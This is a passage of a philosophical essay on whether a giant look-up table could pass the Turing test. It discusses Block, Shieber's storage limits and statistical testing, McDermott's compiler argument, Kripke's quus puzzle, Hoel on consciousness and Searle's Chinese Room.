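Only the last row uses a storage density that an engineer might recognise, about 125 gigabytes in the space of a small sugar cube. A ball of this material two miles across could hold the table for a conversation of about nineteen words.

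In a blog post, *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), Shieber puts the limit at "no more than a few seconds" and says that he assumes nothing beyond the laws of physics. That claim is a little too strong, because the figure also depends on the size of the store and on what engineers can build. Storing one bit per Planck volume gives a limit of 27 seconds. A stricter limit from quantum gravity, which depends on a region's surface area rather than its volume, gives about 18. Shieber argues that limits this short are incompatible with the notion of a Turing test, and Turing himself wrote of five minutes of questioning.

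Other assumptions could lengthen or shorten the test that a table filling the universe can cover. In Block's tree only the tester's words create new branches, so if the machine does half the talking, the test can last about twice as long. But a tester doesn't have to speak ordinary English. If any of McDermott's 10,000 words can follow any other, each word carries 13.3 bits instead of five, and the table runs out after about 14 seconds. Under any of these assumptions, the table could not cover five minutes, let alone an hour.

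### Growth instead of infinity

Even enormous changes in the assumptions barely change these results, because each second of speech multiplies the size of the table by about 100,000. Doubling the available storage, or letting the table skip half of all possible conversations, adds only six hundredths of a second to the test. Shieber finds that even if his estimate of the universe's capacity were too low by a thousand orders of magnitude, the test would need to be only 800 words long, or four minutes.

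This exponential growth makes the table impossible even when the number of questions the tester might ask is finite, although people usually attribute the impossibility to infinity. If the tester asks "Is *n* even?" only for numbers below a billion, a table with one bit for each answer takes up 125 megabytes and fits easily on a phone. If the tester uses numbers of up to 200 digits, the table needs 10<sup>200</sup> bits and won't fit anywhere. The full list of such questions is infinite in both cases, and the second table is impossible because the tester can ask longer questions.

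The 2015 paper on algorithmic cognition suggests a possible exception to the finite table. People can make some sense of "the meaning of meaning", and perhaps of "the meaning of the meaning of meaning", with no obvious depth at which they would have to stop, whereas a finite table would have to stop somewhere. But at 200 words a minute, nobody could get through more than about 4,000 levels in an hour. Since the phrase has only one version at each level, a table could cover them all with about 4,000 extra entries. Even an endless series of questions adds few entries to the table for a finite conversation, as long as the series doesn't branch.

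The argument from infinity would therefore be better if its third step relied on a large finite number instead. That step now says that a physical system has room for only finitely many entries. It could say that a physical system has room for far fewer entries than there are conversations a tester might hold in five minutes. This version applies to tests that people could actually run. It still assumes that the machine would have done well in conversations that never took place, an assumption Shieber defends with a separate statistical argument. Its conclusion also depends on physics, so it holds only for machines in a universe like ours.

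### Logical and physical possibility

Block replies that the table's size doesn't matter, because he only needs the machine to be logically possible, whether or not anyone could build it. He is arguing against the view that intelligence is the capacity to give sensible replies. If that view were true, nothing could have the capacity without being intelligent, even in an imaginary universe much larger than ours. One coherent description of an unintelligent machine with that capacity is therefore enough to refute it.

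Shieber agrees that the machine is conceivable and that passing the test therefore doesn't logically guarantee intelligence. He is interested in what we can infer about a machine that passes in the actual universe. The two positions are compatible. Two people could logically have the same fingerprints, so a person can't be defined as a set of fingerprints, but a detective can usually still identify someone by them. The reply about memorising is closer to the detective's reasoning, because we start from a machine that gives good answers and try to work out how it does so. Physical impossibility is enough to rule out the table as an explanation.

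If we ignore physics, a look-up table could pass even an endless test. Block describes a variant in which the programmers keep adding to the tape while the conversation goes on. They never see the tester's questions, so they aren't secretly answering them, and they stay far enough ahead that the machine never runs out. The table is finite at every moment, however long the test lasts.

Block also suggested that his machine might be physically possible, not just logically possible. As far as he knew, nothing in physics ruled out infinitely divisible matter. He wrote that the information stored in a given space might have no limit in a region made of such matter, so the tapes might fit into a volume the size of a human head. Creatures the size of electrons could do the recording. Shieber replies that current physics rules this out, because the limit on information based on surface area holds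 however finely matter divides.

Block argued that even if the tiny creatures would break the laws of physics, they wouldn't break any law of human psychology, since people just like us could live alongside them. He concluded that the link between intelligence and sensible replies can't be a psychological law either. This is a good point against someone who proposes such a law, but it doesn't show that the machine would be any easier to build.

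### Saving memory with tricks

Block's remaining suggestion was to shrink the table by restricting the tester to Basic English, a simplified form of the language with 850 words. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the number of possible remarks stays below the number of Planck volumes in the observable universe as long as remarks have at most 46 words. With 850 words, that limit rises only to 63.

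Block thought human weakness would help more. A perfect table performs much better than it needs to, because real people misread questions, lose interest, ramble and complain about the test. He thought a builder might match most people by combining a fairly small number of trees with tricks like those in ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 program, which imitated a psychiatrist. ELIZA looked for key words. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it would ask what else came to mind when they thought of their father. When it found no key word, it could return to an earlier remark or use a stock line. Block admitted that such tricks only postpone the combinatorial explosion, but he thought the delay might be long enough to imitate a human conversation.

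McDermott replies that "one man's tricks are another man's trade". Suppose the tester gives his name as Pradeep and warns the machine that he will check later whether it remembers. A pure table needs a separate huge subtree for each possible name, all identical except for the name. A programmer would store the name in a register, a labelled memory location, and use one subtree for everybody. This shrinks the table, but the machine now remembers something it has heard and uses it later, which is no longer just looking up an answer. McDermott says that nobody has shown how to shrink the table significantly without serious research on how language and conversation work, and that anyone who thinks a short list of tricks would do it should produce the program.

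He also says that registers and similar devices won't reduce the total much, which isn't quite right if only size matters. A rule to ignore everything except the tester's latest remark would cut the table from 10<sup>18,376</sup> entries to about 10<sup>367</sup>. But the machine could no longer say what the tester's first question was, and it would still need more entries than the universe could hold. The builder would have to add rules for keeping track of the conversation and for treating differently worded remarks alike. To get from 10<sup>367</sup> entries to the 10<sup>28</sup> bits in Shieber's mile-radius ball, those rules would have to replace all but one in every 10<sup>339</sup> entries, even if each remaining entry took up only one bit.

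## What a finite sample of unseen questions can establish

A table of the answers a machine has given would fit on a small disk. To rule out a table, a tester has to show that the machine would also have correctly answered questions nobody asked. No list of correct answers can prove this, because the next answer might be wrong. But if the tester chooses the questions well, a sample can make it very likely, just as pollsters can learn about millions of voters from a thousand interviews.

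### How often a table gets through

Suppose a tester draws *k* questions independently, and a table has entries for a share *c* of the test space, with each question weighted by how likely the tester is to ask it. If the table fails whenever it has no entry, it passes the test with probability *c<sup>k</sup>*. A table with 90% coverage passes ten questions about 35% of the time and fifty about 0.5% of the time. A table with 99% coverage still passes fifty about 60% of the time.

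The formula assumes that the machine can't guess. If it guesses correctly with probability *g*, its chance of answering each question correctly is *c* + (1 − *c*)*g*. With four-way multiple choice, the 90% table passes fifty questions about 2% of the time. Open-ended questions mostly avoid this problem, since a machine is unlikely to guess the sum of two thirty-digit numbers.

Testers usually don't know *c* and have to infer it from the results. A machine that fails a share *f* of the questions passes *k* of them with probability (1 − *f*)<sup>*k*</sup>, which drops to 5% when *f* is about 3/*k*. So *k* passes without a failure put the failure rate below roughly 3/*k* at 95% confidence. This upper limit is 6% after fifty questions and 1% after three hundred. Medical researchers use the same "rule of three" when a trial turns up no side effects. According to *Systematic reviews of adverse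 effects*, they still can't conclude that the treatment has none. Similarly, a tester can't conclude that a machine never fails.

A 95% confidence level also does not mean that the machine has a 95% chance of containing a general procedure. Suppose that one in a thousand submitted machines contains one, and the rest are tables that cover 90% of the questions. About five of the 999 tables will pass a fifty-question test along with the one machine that has a general procedure, so a machine that passes is probably a table. A table passes a hundred-question test less than once in 37,000 attempts, and a machine that passes has about a 97% chance of containing a general procedure.

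### An infinite test space with unequal chances

A finite table can cover more than a negligible share of an infinite test space, so *c* need not be close to zero. It would be if every question were equally likely, but no tester can arrange this. The possible questions are countably infinite, meaning that one could write them in an endless list. Their probabilities must add up to 1, but equal probabilities would add up to zero if each were zero, and to more than 1 after enough questions if each were above zero.

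The probabilities must therefore be unequal and add up to 1. So for any margin, however small, a finite table can cover enough questions to bring their total probability within that margin of 1.

For example, a tester might toss a coin until it lands heads, and use the number of tosses as the number of digits in both numbers of a sum. Both numbers then have *n* digits with probability 1/2<sup>*n*</sup>, so on average half of the sums use one-digit numbers and a quarter use two-digit numbers. The questions have no maximum length, but a table of the million pairs of numbers from 0 to 999 contains the answer 87.5% of the time, and has about a 7% chance of answering all of twenty questions correctly.

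The table's builder can improve on this by adding digits, each of which halves the share of questions the table misses but makes the table a hundred times larger. With ten-digit numbers, the table has 10<sup>20</sup> entries, misses about one question in a thousand and passes a test of twenty questions 98% of the time.

Now suppose the tester uses only thirty-digit numbers and makes them all equally likely. There are about 8 × 10<sup>59</sup> possible pairs. Even if the builder fills a million-entry table with thirty-digit sums, the table covers only about one pair in 10<sup>54</sup>, so it will almost never answer even one of the twenty questions. This finite test is much harder for a table than the infinite one, because the tester has spread the probability more evenly.

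Choi recommends a test of this sort, in which the tester picks numbers too large for anyone to have plausibly stored the answers, and says that "one probe past the stored range suffices" to expose a table. One correct thirty-digit sum is strong evidence against a table, but a wrong one is weaker evidence for a table, since people who add such numbers by hand sometimes forget a carry. Choi's definition of knowing concerns everything a system could produce, so it needs no assumption about how likely each question is. A tester does need such an assumption, because he can ask only some of the questions.

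### Choosing the questions

For any way of choosing questions, some finite table does well, but for any finite table, some way of choosing questions defeats it. The result of a test therefore depends heavily on whether the builder has to fix the table before or after the tester fixes how the questions will be chosen.

The tester should draw the questions only after the builder has finished the machine. Otherwise, a builder who learns the questions can pass a test of twenty with a table of twenty entries. If the tester's method favours some questions, as the coin-tossing method does, a builder who knows only the method can still do well by storing the likeliest ones.

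The questions also have to stay secret until the machine answers them. Shieber describes the "cooked demo", in which a questioner keeps to a line of conversation she knows the program handles well. The transcript looks like one from a real test. Only the questioner knows whether she chose her questions at random and kept them to herself, so in Shieber's view a Turing test is evidence for her but not for people who read about it later. An anonymous reviewer pointed out that published experiments have the same weakness. Shieber agreed, and said that readers rely on trust in scientific publishing, which rests partly on how rarely results fail to replicate. By the same reasoning, a sceptical reader of a transcript can test the machine with her own questions. Questions that have already been published are less useful, because a builder can store them.

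The third requirement is a wide spread of possible questions, so that no single one is likely to come up. If no question has a probability above *q*, a table with *M* entries covers at most *M* × *q* of the test. For example, if each question has at most a one-in-a-billion chance of coming up, a table with a million entries covers at most 0.1% of the test.

But a wide spread of questions isn't enough if one reply suits nearly all of them. Almost all of the roughly 10<sup>988</sup> remarks of 500 characters that McDermott counted are gibberish. If a tester chose among them uniformly at random, a machine could pass by always replying that it couldn't make sense of the message. So the questions have to call for different answers, as sums do.

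The tester must also make sure the machine isn't getting its answers from somebody else. Block imagines a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once, with black against the first and white against the second. He copies each one's moves in his game against the other, and so appears to play brilliantly against both. Shieber gives a six-line program that does the same with two Turing tests at once, by sending each judge's remarks to the other. Neither judge would find anything wrong with the replies, because an intelligent person wrote them.

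### Shieber's interactive proof

In his 2007 paper, Shieber used statistical reasoning of this kind to defend the Turing test against Block. He started with a view he called the occasional conception of intelligence, on which a machine is intelligent if it gives sensible replies to some sequence of remarks. Nobody seems to have held this view, and it is easy to refute, because a monkey hitting keys at random has a tiny chance of typing a sensible conversation.

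Block had already proposed a better account, which Shieber calls the capacity conception: a machine is intelligent if it has the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks, "whatever they may be". This excludes a monkey that types sensible replies for an hour by luck, and a machine that does well only because the tester asked easy questions. Block spoke of a capacity because an intelligent being might be paralysed, or might prefer to act stupid, but could still reply sensibly under other conditions.

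Block's look-up table has this capacity for any test up to its time limit, but Block thought the table had "the intelligence of a toaster". Shieber's compact conception therefore adds that the machine must have the capacity without needing storage that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation.

Block had considered a similar amendment, which required an intelligent system to avert an exponential explosion of search. He objected that this condition is about what happens inside the machine, so anyone who adopts it has given up a purely behavioural account of intelligence. He also thought "avert" was ambiguous. If it means avoiding the explosion, human beings may not qualify, since our minds may only postpone it for long enough to get by. If it means postponing the explosion, some version of his table might qualify. Finally, he called the amendment ad hoc, since somebody might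 think of another counterexample that it didn't exclude. His own example was a computer that works out what you would type by calculating the paths of all the particles in your body. It might avoid the explosion, but Block thought it wouldn't be intelligent.

Shieber accepts that the condition is about the inside of the machine, but argues that a tester can check it from outside. He also argues that his own version is not ad hoc, because limiting storage is a precise way of saying that the machine must not have memorised its replies. To reduce the ambiguity, he restates the condition as a requirement that the machine can handle conversations at least as long as the logarithm of its storage capacity. A table that only delays the exponential growth in storage will run out of entries before conversations reach that length.

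To check for a capacity, the tester has to generalise from some conversations to all the others. In *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?* (2006), a short version of the argument for computer scientists, Shieber identifies this step with Hume's problem of induction, since no run of good conversations logically implies that the next one will be good. He proposes to replace logical proof with interactive proof, which Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in 1985. In an interactive proof, a verifier questions a prover and reaches a conclusion that has a small, known chance of being wrong.

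Shieber's example uses two large networks of points and lines. The prover says that they have different structures, and the verifier has no practical way to check this herself. She secretly tosses a coin to pick one network, scrambles its layout and asks the prover which one it was. If the structures differ, a prover who can compare them will always answer correctly. If they are the same, the scrambled copy matches both and he can only guess, so he would get twenty rounds in a row right about once in a million attempts.

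Shieber similarly compares a series of Turing tests to throwing darts at random at a partly red board and using the share that land on red to estimate how much of the board is red. He doesn't require perfection, because people sometimes say foolish things. He counts a machine as having the general capacity if it would reply sensibly in at least half of all possible conversations, and he lets it pass if it does so in at least three quarters of the *k* conversations in the sample. The probability that a machine without the capacity passes is then less than *e*<sup>−*k*/16</sup>.

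For a hundred conversations, this limit is about 1 in 500, and for a thousand it is about 1 in 10<sup>27</sup>. For three hundred, Shieber gives 1 in 10<sup>10</sup>, although his formula gives only about 1 in 140 million. The error doesn't matter, because the actual chance is far below the formula's limit. A machine that replies sensibly exactly half the time would reach three quarters in a sample of three hundred only about once in 10<sup>18</sup> attempts. The chance of wrongly failing someone who replies sensibly in 90% or more of all conversations also shrinks exponentially as the sample grows.

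The demand for limited storage depends on the same inference. A table of only the sampled conversations grows in proportion to the sample. But if the machine can handle half of all possible conversations, a table would need entries for that half and would still be too large to fit in the universe. Shieber concludes that a machine that passes enough tests of at least a minute each almost certainly has the capacity and isn't relying on a table. This is enough for the reply about memorising, which doesn't require the machine to answer every question correctly.

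Shieber has the tester sample uniformly from a space of conversations that is "perhaps infinite", but no one can sample uniformly from an infinite set of conversations. The simplest repair is to limit their length, which makes the space finite and doesn't weaken his argument, since his tests are short anyway. He would also have to exclude gibberish. "Half of all possible conversations" then means half of those the tester might have held, weighted by their probability, and the result is only as general as the tester's choice of questions.

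Shieber also assumes the compact conception. He says that he has answered only Block's argument against the Turing test, and that some other argument might still succeed.

### Plus and quus

Any finite set of answers fits infinitely many rules. The philosopher Saul Kripke built a famous puzzle on this in his 1982 book on Wittgenstein, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) discusses the puzzle at length. Suppose a woman who has only ever added numbers below 57 works out 68 + 57 and gets 125. A sceptic tells her that she should have said 5. He suggests that by "plus" she has always meant "quus", a function that gives the ordinary sum if both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. All her earlier sums fit quus as well as they fit plus.

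Kripke called the suggestion "absolutely wild", but he asked what fact about her made it false. His sceptic allows her perfect knowledge of her own past behaviour and of everything in her mind, so the question is what makes it true that she meant one function and not the other, rather than how anyone could find out. A tester has the more ordinary problem of predicting how a machine will answer other questions, and sampling helps with that. If the tester draws thirty-digit numbers, the first question will expose a machine that switches to 5 at 57 or at a billion. But a machine that switches to 5 only for numbers with more than thirty digits would pass every time.

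Such a machine still isn't a look-up table, because to add thirty-digit numbers it must contain something like the carrying procedure, plus an instruction for when to print 5 instead. A tester can therefore be unsure which rule a machine follows and still be confident that it follows a rule. The size of the numbers matters, because a machine that computes Kripke's original quus could be a table of 3,249 sums with 5 as the answer to everything else.

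A natural reply to the sceptic is that addition is the simpler hypothesis. Critics of this reply say that we know what we mean by "plus" without inferring it from our past answers. That is a reasonable objection about our own words, but a tester has to infer the rule of somebody else's machine. It is less clear what counts as simple. In a programming language with quus built in, addition would need an extra instruction. Choi acknowledges a milder form of this problem, since the length of the shortest program for a task can differ by a constant between reference computers. The philosopher David Lewis held that some properties are objectively more natural than others, and that quaddition is "worse by a disjunction". Paul Boghossian replied that he saw no obvious notion of naturalness that covers both physical properties and mathematical functions.

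Looking inside the machine may not settle the matter either. In *Kripke contra computationalism* (2012), the philosopher Edward Feser argues that no physical feature of a computer determines whether it is adding or quadding. Calling an output of 5 a malfunction assumes that the computer is running the addition program, which is what we were trying to establish. *A new problem for naturalizing logico-mathematical knowledge?* (2026) uses Kripke's contrast between an ideal mathematical function and a physical mechanism to argue that physical properties alone do not make anything follow a logical or mathematical rule.

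Another reply appeals to what a person or machine would do under other conditions. The philosopher Simon Blackburn compares this to a glass, which is fragile even where nobody will ever drop it. Similarly, we might say that someone means addition because she would give the right sum for enormous numbers if she could continue her usual procedure. Boghossian objects that the glass would be the same glass on a distant star, whereas she might need a brain the size of the universe to handle the largest numbers. She could also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess with a brain that size, but that doesn't show she has the potential to be world champion.

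The comparison works better for a machine that writes on external paper, because adding paper doesn't change its program. But we would still have to assume that its parts kept working properly through a calculation longer than any real machine could finish, which would raise Feser's question about malfunctions again.

Choi says the ambiguity disappears once somebody specifies the domain. This is true of correctness, because if the tester has asked for sums, 5 is the wrong answer to 68 + 57, whatever rule produced it. But specifying the domain determines only which answers are correct, and the tester still has to rely on the sample to predict what the machine will print.

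## Whether a look-up table must lack understanding

Shieber's *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* calls memorised answers the best argument against judging a machine by its behaviour. The argument assumes that a machine with memorised answers doesn't understand them. If a look-up table could understand, a tester would have no reason to rule one out. Choi defines knowledge so that a system that memorises doesn't count as knowing anything. Most people rely on intuition instead. McDermott says that almost everyone who hears about Block's machine agrees that it isn't intelligent, but he thinks they agree too quickly.

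### Block's toaster

Block compares his machine to a toaster to make the point that any intelligence it shows belongs to its programmers. If it answers a remark with a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun for exactly that point in the conversation, and the others may praise that programmer's cleverness.

Block argues that a computer could be intelligent in its own right even if people designed it. If engineers build in general methods for learning and solving problems, the machine's successes are its own, just as our intelligence is our own even though our parents produced us.

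Block compares the table to a two-way radio. A radio gives sensible replies if an intelligent person is at the other end, but nobody thinks the radio is intelligent. But the person at the other end has to hear each question, while the table's programmers finish their work before the tester types anything. So the table itself has a capacity to give sensible replies, which the radio lacks. This matters because the view Block is attacking defines intelligence as that capacity.

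In a footnote, Block says that the table is unintelligent because its information processing is "of the most elementary sort", not because its intelligence is borrowed, as the radio comparison might suggest. If a cosmic accident produced the same table, he says, it would have no programmers to borrow intelligence from but would be just as unintelligent.

Block concludes that two systems could give the same replies in every possible situation, and yet one could be intelligent and the other not, because of how they produce the replies. He calls this view psychologism. It holds only that some kinds of processing are not good enough for intelligence, so it doesn't require intelligent beings to think the way humans do. If we met Martians who behaved like us but had very different psychological mechanisms, Block says, it would be crude chauvinism to deny that they were intelligent.

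Block says the table lacks the necessary "richness", which may have something to do with applying general principles, and he admits he can't say much more. But he points out that we could reject a definition of life that implied paper clips were alive, even if we had no better one.

### How earlier thoughts lead to later ones

*Four Challenges to Functionalism*, a textbook chapter by the philosophers David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson, gives a more specific reason. Someone who can find a square root only by looking it up in a table doesn't fully understand what a square root is, and Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson think our intuition about Blockhead extends naturally from familiar cases like this one.

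Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson then argue that thinking requires later thoughts to arise from earlier ones in the right way. If a brain scientist's probe gave someone the crucial idea for a proof, the proof wouldn't be a sign of that person's intelligence. In a look-up table, the conversation determines which entry the machine uses next but doesn't affect what any entry contains. They compare this to a recipe for roast duck that refers the cook to another recipe for the sauce but has no influence on that recipe's contents.

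A look-up table can still have memory. It can repeat a tester's name when she asks for it later, because the entry it uses depends on the whole conversation so far. But it never combines two pieces of information. A person who hears that a meeting is at noon and that the journey takes two hours can work out that she has to leave by ten. The table can print "I'd better leave by ten", but nothing in the machine during the conversation corresponds to working that out.

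### McDermott's ground rules

According to McDermott, people who compare the table to someone looking up square roots are making a common mistake. They imagine a person doing the job of one part of a computer, then assume that the whole computer understands no more than that person would. He thinks Searle makes the same mistake with the man in the Chinese Room. McDermott says we should ask whether the table as a whole understands, and he sets three ground rules for doing so.

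His first rule, against tricks that save space, keeps the discussion to pure tables.

The second rule forbids building the table by having intelligent beings act out all the conversations. McDermott starts with an actor who secretly answers the tester's questions while pretending to be Block's Aunt Bertha, which is obviously cheating. He then imagines 10<sup>367</sup> tiny actors who each record a reply to one possible remark, so that the tester hears whichever recording fits. Next, the actors stay two remarks ahead, then three, and so on until they have recorded the whole table in advance. McDermott sees no point in this series at which the tester stops communicating with the actors, so he disqualifies the finished table too.

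There seems to be such a point. In every version but the last, the actors learn some of what the tester has said before they record the remaining replies. In the last version they learn nothing, which is how Block distinguished his machine from a radio. Commenting online as NedBlock (2010), he also said that using live, intelligent people to store the replies was the whole idea, and that the resulting machine would have "the intelligence of a juke-box". The second rule therefore forbids the construction he had in mind. But this doesn't weaken his argument much, because he thinks a table produced by accident would be equally unintelligent.

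McDermott's third rule is that we must leave open the possibility of a computer model that accounts for everything about a human mind except perhaps conscious experience. Such a model would have beliefs and intentions. Someone who thinks this is impossible already believes that no program could be intelligent, so they don't need a special argument about look-up tables.

### From a model of Aunt Bertha to a table

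Suppose, then, that there is an accurate computer model of Aunt Bertha, with a knowledge base that stores much of what she believes. McDermott shows how a compiler, a program that translates and speeds up other programs, could turn the model into a table:

1. The original program reads a remark, works out a reply using the knowledge base, updates the knowledge base and waits for the next remark. It repeats this until the hour is up.
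2. The compiler lists every possible opening remark and creates a separate branch of the program for each.
3. Within a branch, the remark and the knowledge base are both known. The compiler can therefore work out the reply in advance and replace all the reasoning with an instruction to print it. It also works out the updated knowledge base.
4. The compiler does the same for every possible second remark, then every third remark, until each branch has used up its hour.
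5. The program no longer needs the knowledge bases, so the compiler discards them. After some rearranging, what remains is a list of rules that say what to print after each possible sequence of remarks.

This list is equivalent to Block's table. The technique is called partial evaluation, and real compilers use it on a much smaller scale. McDermott admits that nobody in our universe would have a reason to take it this far, but he says that anyone who can conceive of the table should be able to conceive of making it this way.

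The program's abilities never change, and McDermott finds no plausible point at which it would stop being intelligent or lose its mental states. He concludes that if the model has beliefs, so does the table, although its life lasts only an hour. He doesn't think that every table has beliefs, since almost all randomly assembled tables would print gibberish. But any table that passes the test might be an optimised version of a mind, so we can't simply assume that it lacks intelligence.

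He also has an argument that doesn't involve a compiler. If a computer runs for only an hour and never returns to an earlier state, its possible histories form a tree like the one in Block's machine. This is true even of a computer that reasons about every reply, which isn't a look-up table because it works out its replies when it needs them. The argument shows only that we can't tell how a machine works from a tree diagram of its behaviour.

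### What the transformation preserves

The weak step is the assumption that the compiler preserves mental states. In an appendix, McDermott calls its changes "behavior-preserving", and his proof establishes only that. A compiler could likewise take a program that multiplies single-digit numbers, work out all 81 products, and replace the program with a list of them. The list gives the same answers without multiplying anything, because the compiler has already done the multiplication.

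This suggests an answer to McDermott's question about when the intelligence disappears. After one round of changes, the program's first reply is ready-made, but the others still require thinking. Each further round makes one more reply ready-made, so in a conversation with fifty exchanges, the last of the thinking disappears in the fiftieth round. A band could similarly replace the songs in its concert with recordings, one at a time, until nobody was playing, and the audience might never hear a difference.

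The compiler has to compute the model's replies in every possible conversation. McDermott describes the transformations as "perfectly mindless", but he also explains partial evaluation as performing some of a program's operations in advance. If the model has mental states when it runs, it plausibly also has them when the compiler carries out its reasoning. The table would then be a record of the model's thinking, much like the actors' recordings that the second rule excludes. McDermott could reply that the model is an earlier version of the table and not somebody else, but a recording of Aunt Bertha isn't Aunt Bertha, even if she is the only person on it.

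The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a similar point about consciousness in *GAZP vs. GLUT* (2008). He says that using a specification of a human brain to calculate a giant look-up table would create enormous numbers of people, some of them in extreme pain. The finished table would be like a cellphone, which can talk about consciousness because there is a conscious person on the line. Yudkowsky thinks a table found by pure chance would not be conscious. Block likewise denies that the table's origin could make it intelligent. He wrote in 1981 that it would make no essential difference if the programmers used a psychological theory of Aunt Bertha to choose her replies.

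McDermott's best defence is that the table still has all of the model's dispositions. Behaviourists wanted to define a belief by what a believer would do in various circumstances. They failed partly because they could never finish listing the circumstances, or describe them without mentioning other mental states. McDermott points out that for a one-hour conversation, a finite list can cover everything the table would say without mentioning any mental states. This answers one objection to behaviourism, but it doesn't show that having a belief is just having the right dispositions. Block would say that the table has the dispositions without the belief.

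McDermott's claim that the table keeps the model's mental states therefore depends on the view that Block set out to refute. His more cautious claim, that we can't dismiss the table's intelligence out of hand, is easier to defend, because Block can't say exactly what richness is. But the transformation itself gives no good reason to think the table is intelligent.

### Tables as poor candidates for consciousness

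McDermott leaves conscious experience aside. The neuroscientist Hoel (2026) argued in *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* that a look-up table has minimal potential for conscious experience. "Qualia" is the philosophers' word for the felt qualities of experience. Hoel wants engineers to build AI systems to which as few theories of consciousness as possible could apply, partly to prevent these systems from suffering.

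Hoel divides theories of consciousness by the evidence they use. Some use a system's internal structure or activity, and others combine this with its behaviour. He says that a look-up table provides almost no internal evidence for either kind, because it only matches an input to an entry and reads out the result. If a theory counted the stored entries themselves as evidence, books could be conscious too. This leaves behaviourist theories, which use behaviour alone.

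Hoel thinks behaviourist theories of consciousness face problems that may be insurmountable. Scientists test a theory of consciousness by comparing its predictions with evidence such as what people report. If the predictions are also based entirely on those reports, the two can never disagree, so no experiment could refute the theory. Behaviourist theories also have to ignore brain activity. They have trouble accounting for people who are dreaming or completely paralysed, who may be fully conscious while doing almost nothing. Magnetic stimulation of the brain can make someone see colours, but controlling her speech so that she says she saw them presumably would not.

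These are good reasons to doubt that a table is conscious, but they don't prove that it isn't. The number of theories that exclude tables is weak evidence by itself, since those theories could all be wrong. Hoel speaks of a system's potential for consciousness and leaves open whether anyone could turn this into a probability. julianrdcosta's objection that nobody could build a large enough table matters less here, because Hoel now uses the table as a reference point and asks how close other systems come to it.

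He suggests using techniques such as partial evaluation to move existing neural networks closer to tables while keeping their behaviour roughly the same. McDermott relied on partial evaluation to argue that a table could keep a mind's beliefs. Both could be right only if a system can have beliefs without conscious experience.

### What ruling out a table would achieve

If Block is right, the argument from an infinite space of tests excludes something that lacks understanding. The argument is also compatible with psychologism, because it uses a machine's answers as evidence of how the machine produces them. But it excludes only one kind of unintelligent processing, and Block thinks there may be others.

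Block imagines a robot double of a real person, controlled by a computer that contains a description of that person's psychology. When someone asks the robot who its favourite philosopher is, the computer deduces that the person would say "Heraclitus" and has the robot say it. Block doubts that working out what somebody would think is the same as thinking it. He illustrates this by replacing the computer with a tiny Chinese speaker who makes the deductions from a manual without understanding the question. The robot doesn't need an exponentially growing table, so a longer test wouldn't expose it. Block admits that his case against the robot is incomplete, but anyone who wants to infer understanding from the absence of a table has to answer it.

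On Hoel's view, a machine that isn't a look-up table is a better candidate for consciousness, because more theories could apply to it. Whether it counts as conscious under any of them depends on its internal workings. A network that engineers had turned most of the way into a table could still contain a general procedure, and it might pass the same tests as the original network.

If McDermott is right that a table can keep a mind's beliefs, there is much less reason to exclude tables. An hour of good conversation could be evidence of thought even if the machine had stored every reply. If we accept only his cautious claim, ruling out a table is still useful to a tester who isn't sure whether tables can think. Either way, McDermott assumes that some program could have beliefs. Searle denies this and would say the model of Aunt Bertha understood no more than the table did.

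## Whether ruling out memorisation meets Searle's objection

Suppose a tester's questions rule out a look-up table, and she concludes that the man in the room is following a general procedure. Searle would agree, because he let the man follow any program.

Searle's argument covers every possible program, so ruling out memorisation doesn't answer it. Bishop (2021) raises this objection in *Artificial Intelligence Is Stupid and Causal Reasoning Will Not Fix It* against the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Pearl imagined a "mini Turing test" in which a machine answers questions about causes and effects in a story, and he asked whether it could cheat by storing every possible question with its answer. He attributed this method to Searle and dismissed it because the list would need more entries than there are atoms in the universe. Pearl preferred a machine that works out its answers from a causal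 diagram, which is far more compact than a list. But the man in the room could follow instructions for using such a diagram without knowing which events its symbols stood for.

Choi's proof that a finite rule book for arithmetic must contain an algorithm is also consistent with Searle's story, and Shieber aimed his statistical argument at Block rather than Searle. Using these results against Searle requires a further reason to think that following a general procedure produces understanding. Searle's critics have offered several such reasons, most of them unrelated to infinity.

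### The man who memorises the rules

Searle said the most common objection he heard was the systems reply. According to this reply, the man is like a computer's central processor, only one part of a larger system that includes the rules, the database and the scratch paper. The whole system might understand Chinese even if the man doesn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Ned Block among the first to press this reply. Block also compared his own look-up table to a toaster, but the two positions are consistent because he never held that every system that gives good answers is intelligent.

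Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and the database and do all the calculations in his head. He could then leave the room and hold conversations in Chinese. The whole system would then be inside him, but he still wouldn't know which Chinese word means "hamburger".

In Searle's example, the man memorises a program, much as a child memorises the rule for carrying. He can apply it to questions he has never seen, so he would pass a test designed to detect stored answers. The example already includes someone who generalises but, by his own account, understands no Chinese.

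Some critics reply that the man's head may contain more than one mind. Block and the philosopher David Cole compare the case to multiple personality, with an English speaker and a Chinese speaker in one head, neither of whom knows the other's language. We would learn nothing about the Chinese speaker by asking the English speaker what he understands. Jack Copeland similarly points out that when we catch a cricket ball, modules in our brains solve equations that most of us couldn't.

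Cole also argues that if someone asks the room in Chinese how tall it is or what it had for breakfast, the answers won't describe Searle, whose memories and beliefs play no part in producing them. A single program might even answer in both Chinese and Korean, giving a different life story in each language and denying in each that it knows the other. Cole concludes that any understanding would belong to minds distinct from both Searle and the system that runs them.

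This is a good reason not to rely on Searle's report, but it doesn't show that anybody understands the Chinese. Two characters in a novel can also have incompatible memories without either of them existing. The physicist Roger Penrose rejects the idea of a second mind. He finds it very implausible that carrying out an algorithm could create a disembodied understanding that has no effect on the consciousness of the person doing it.

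*Peirce's revenge on the Chinese Room* (Loginov, Vasilyev and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the operator's ignorance clearly doesn't matter. A tiny demon replaces the neurotransmitters in a native Chinese speaker's brain and carries every signal exactly as they did. The speaker still understands Chinese, although the demon doesn't. According to the paper, Searle could reply that the speaker's brain remains connected to her senses, body and surroundings, whereas the man in the room has only symbols.

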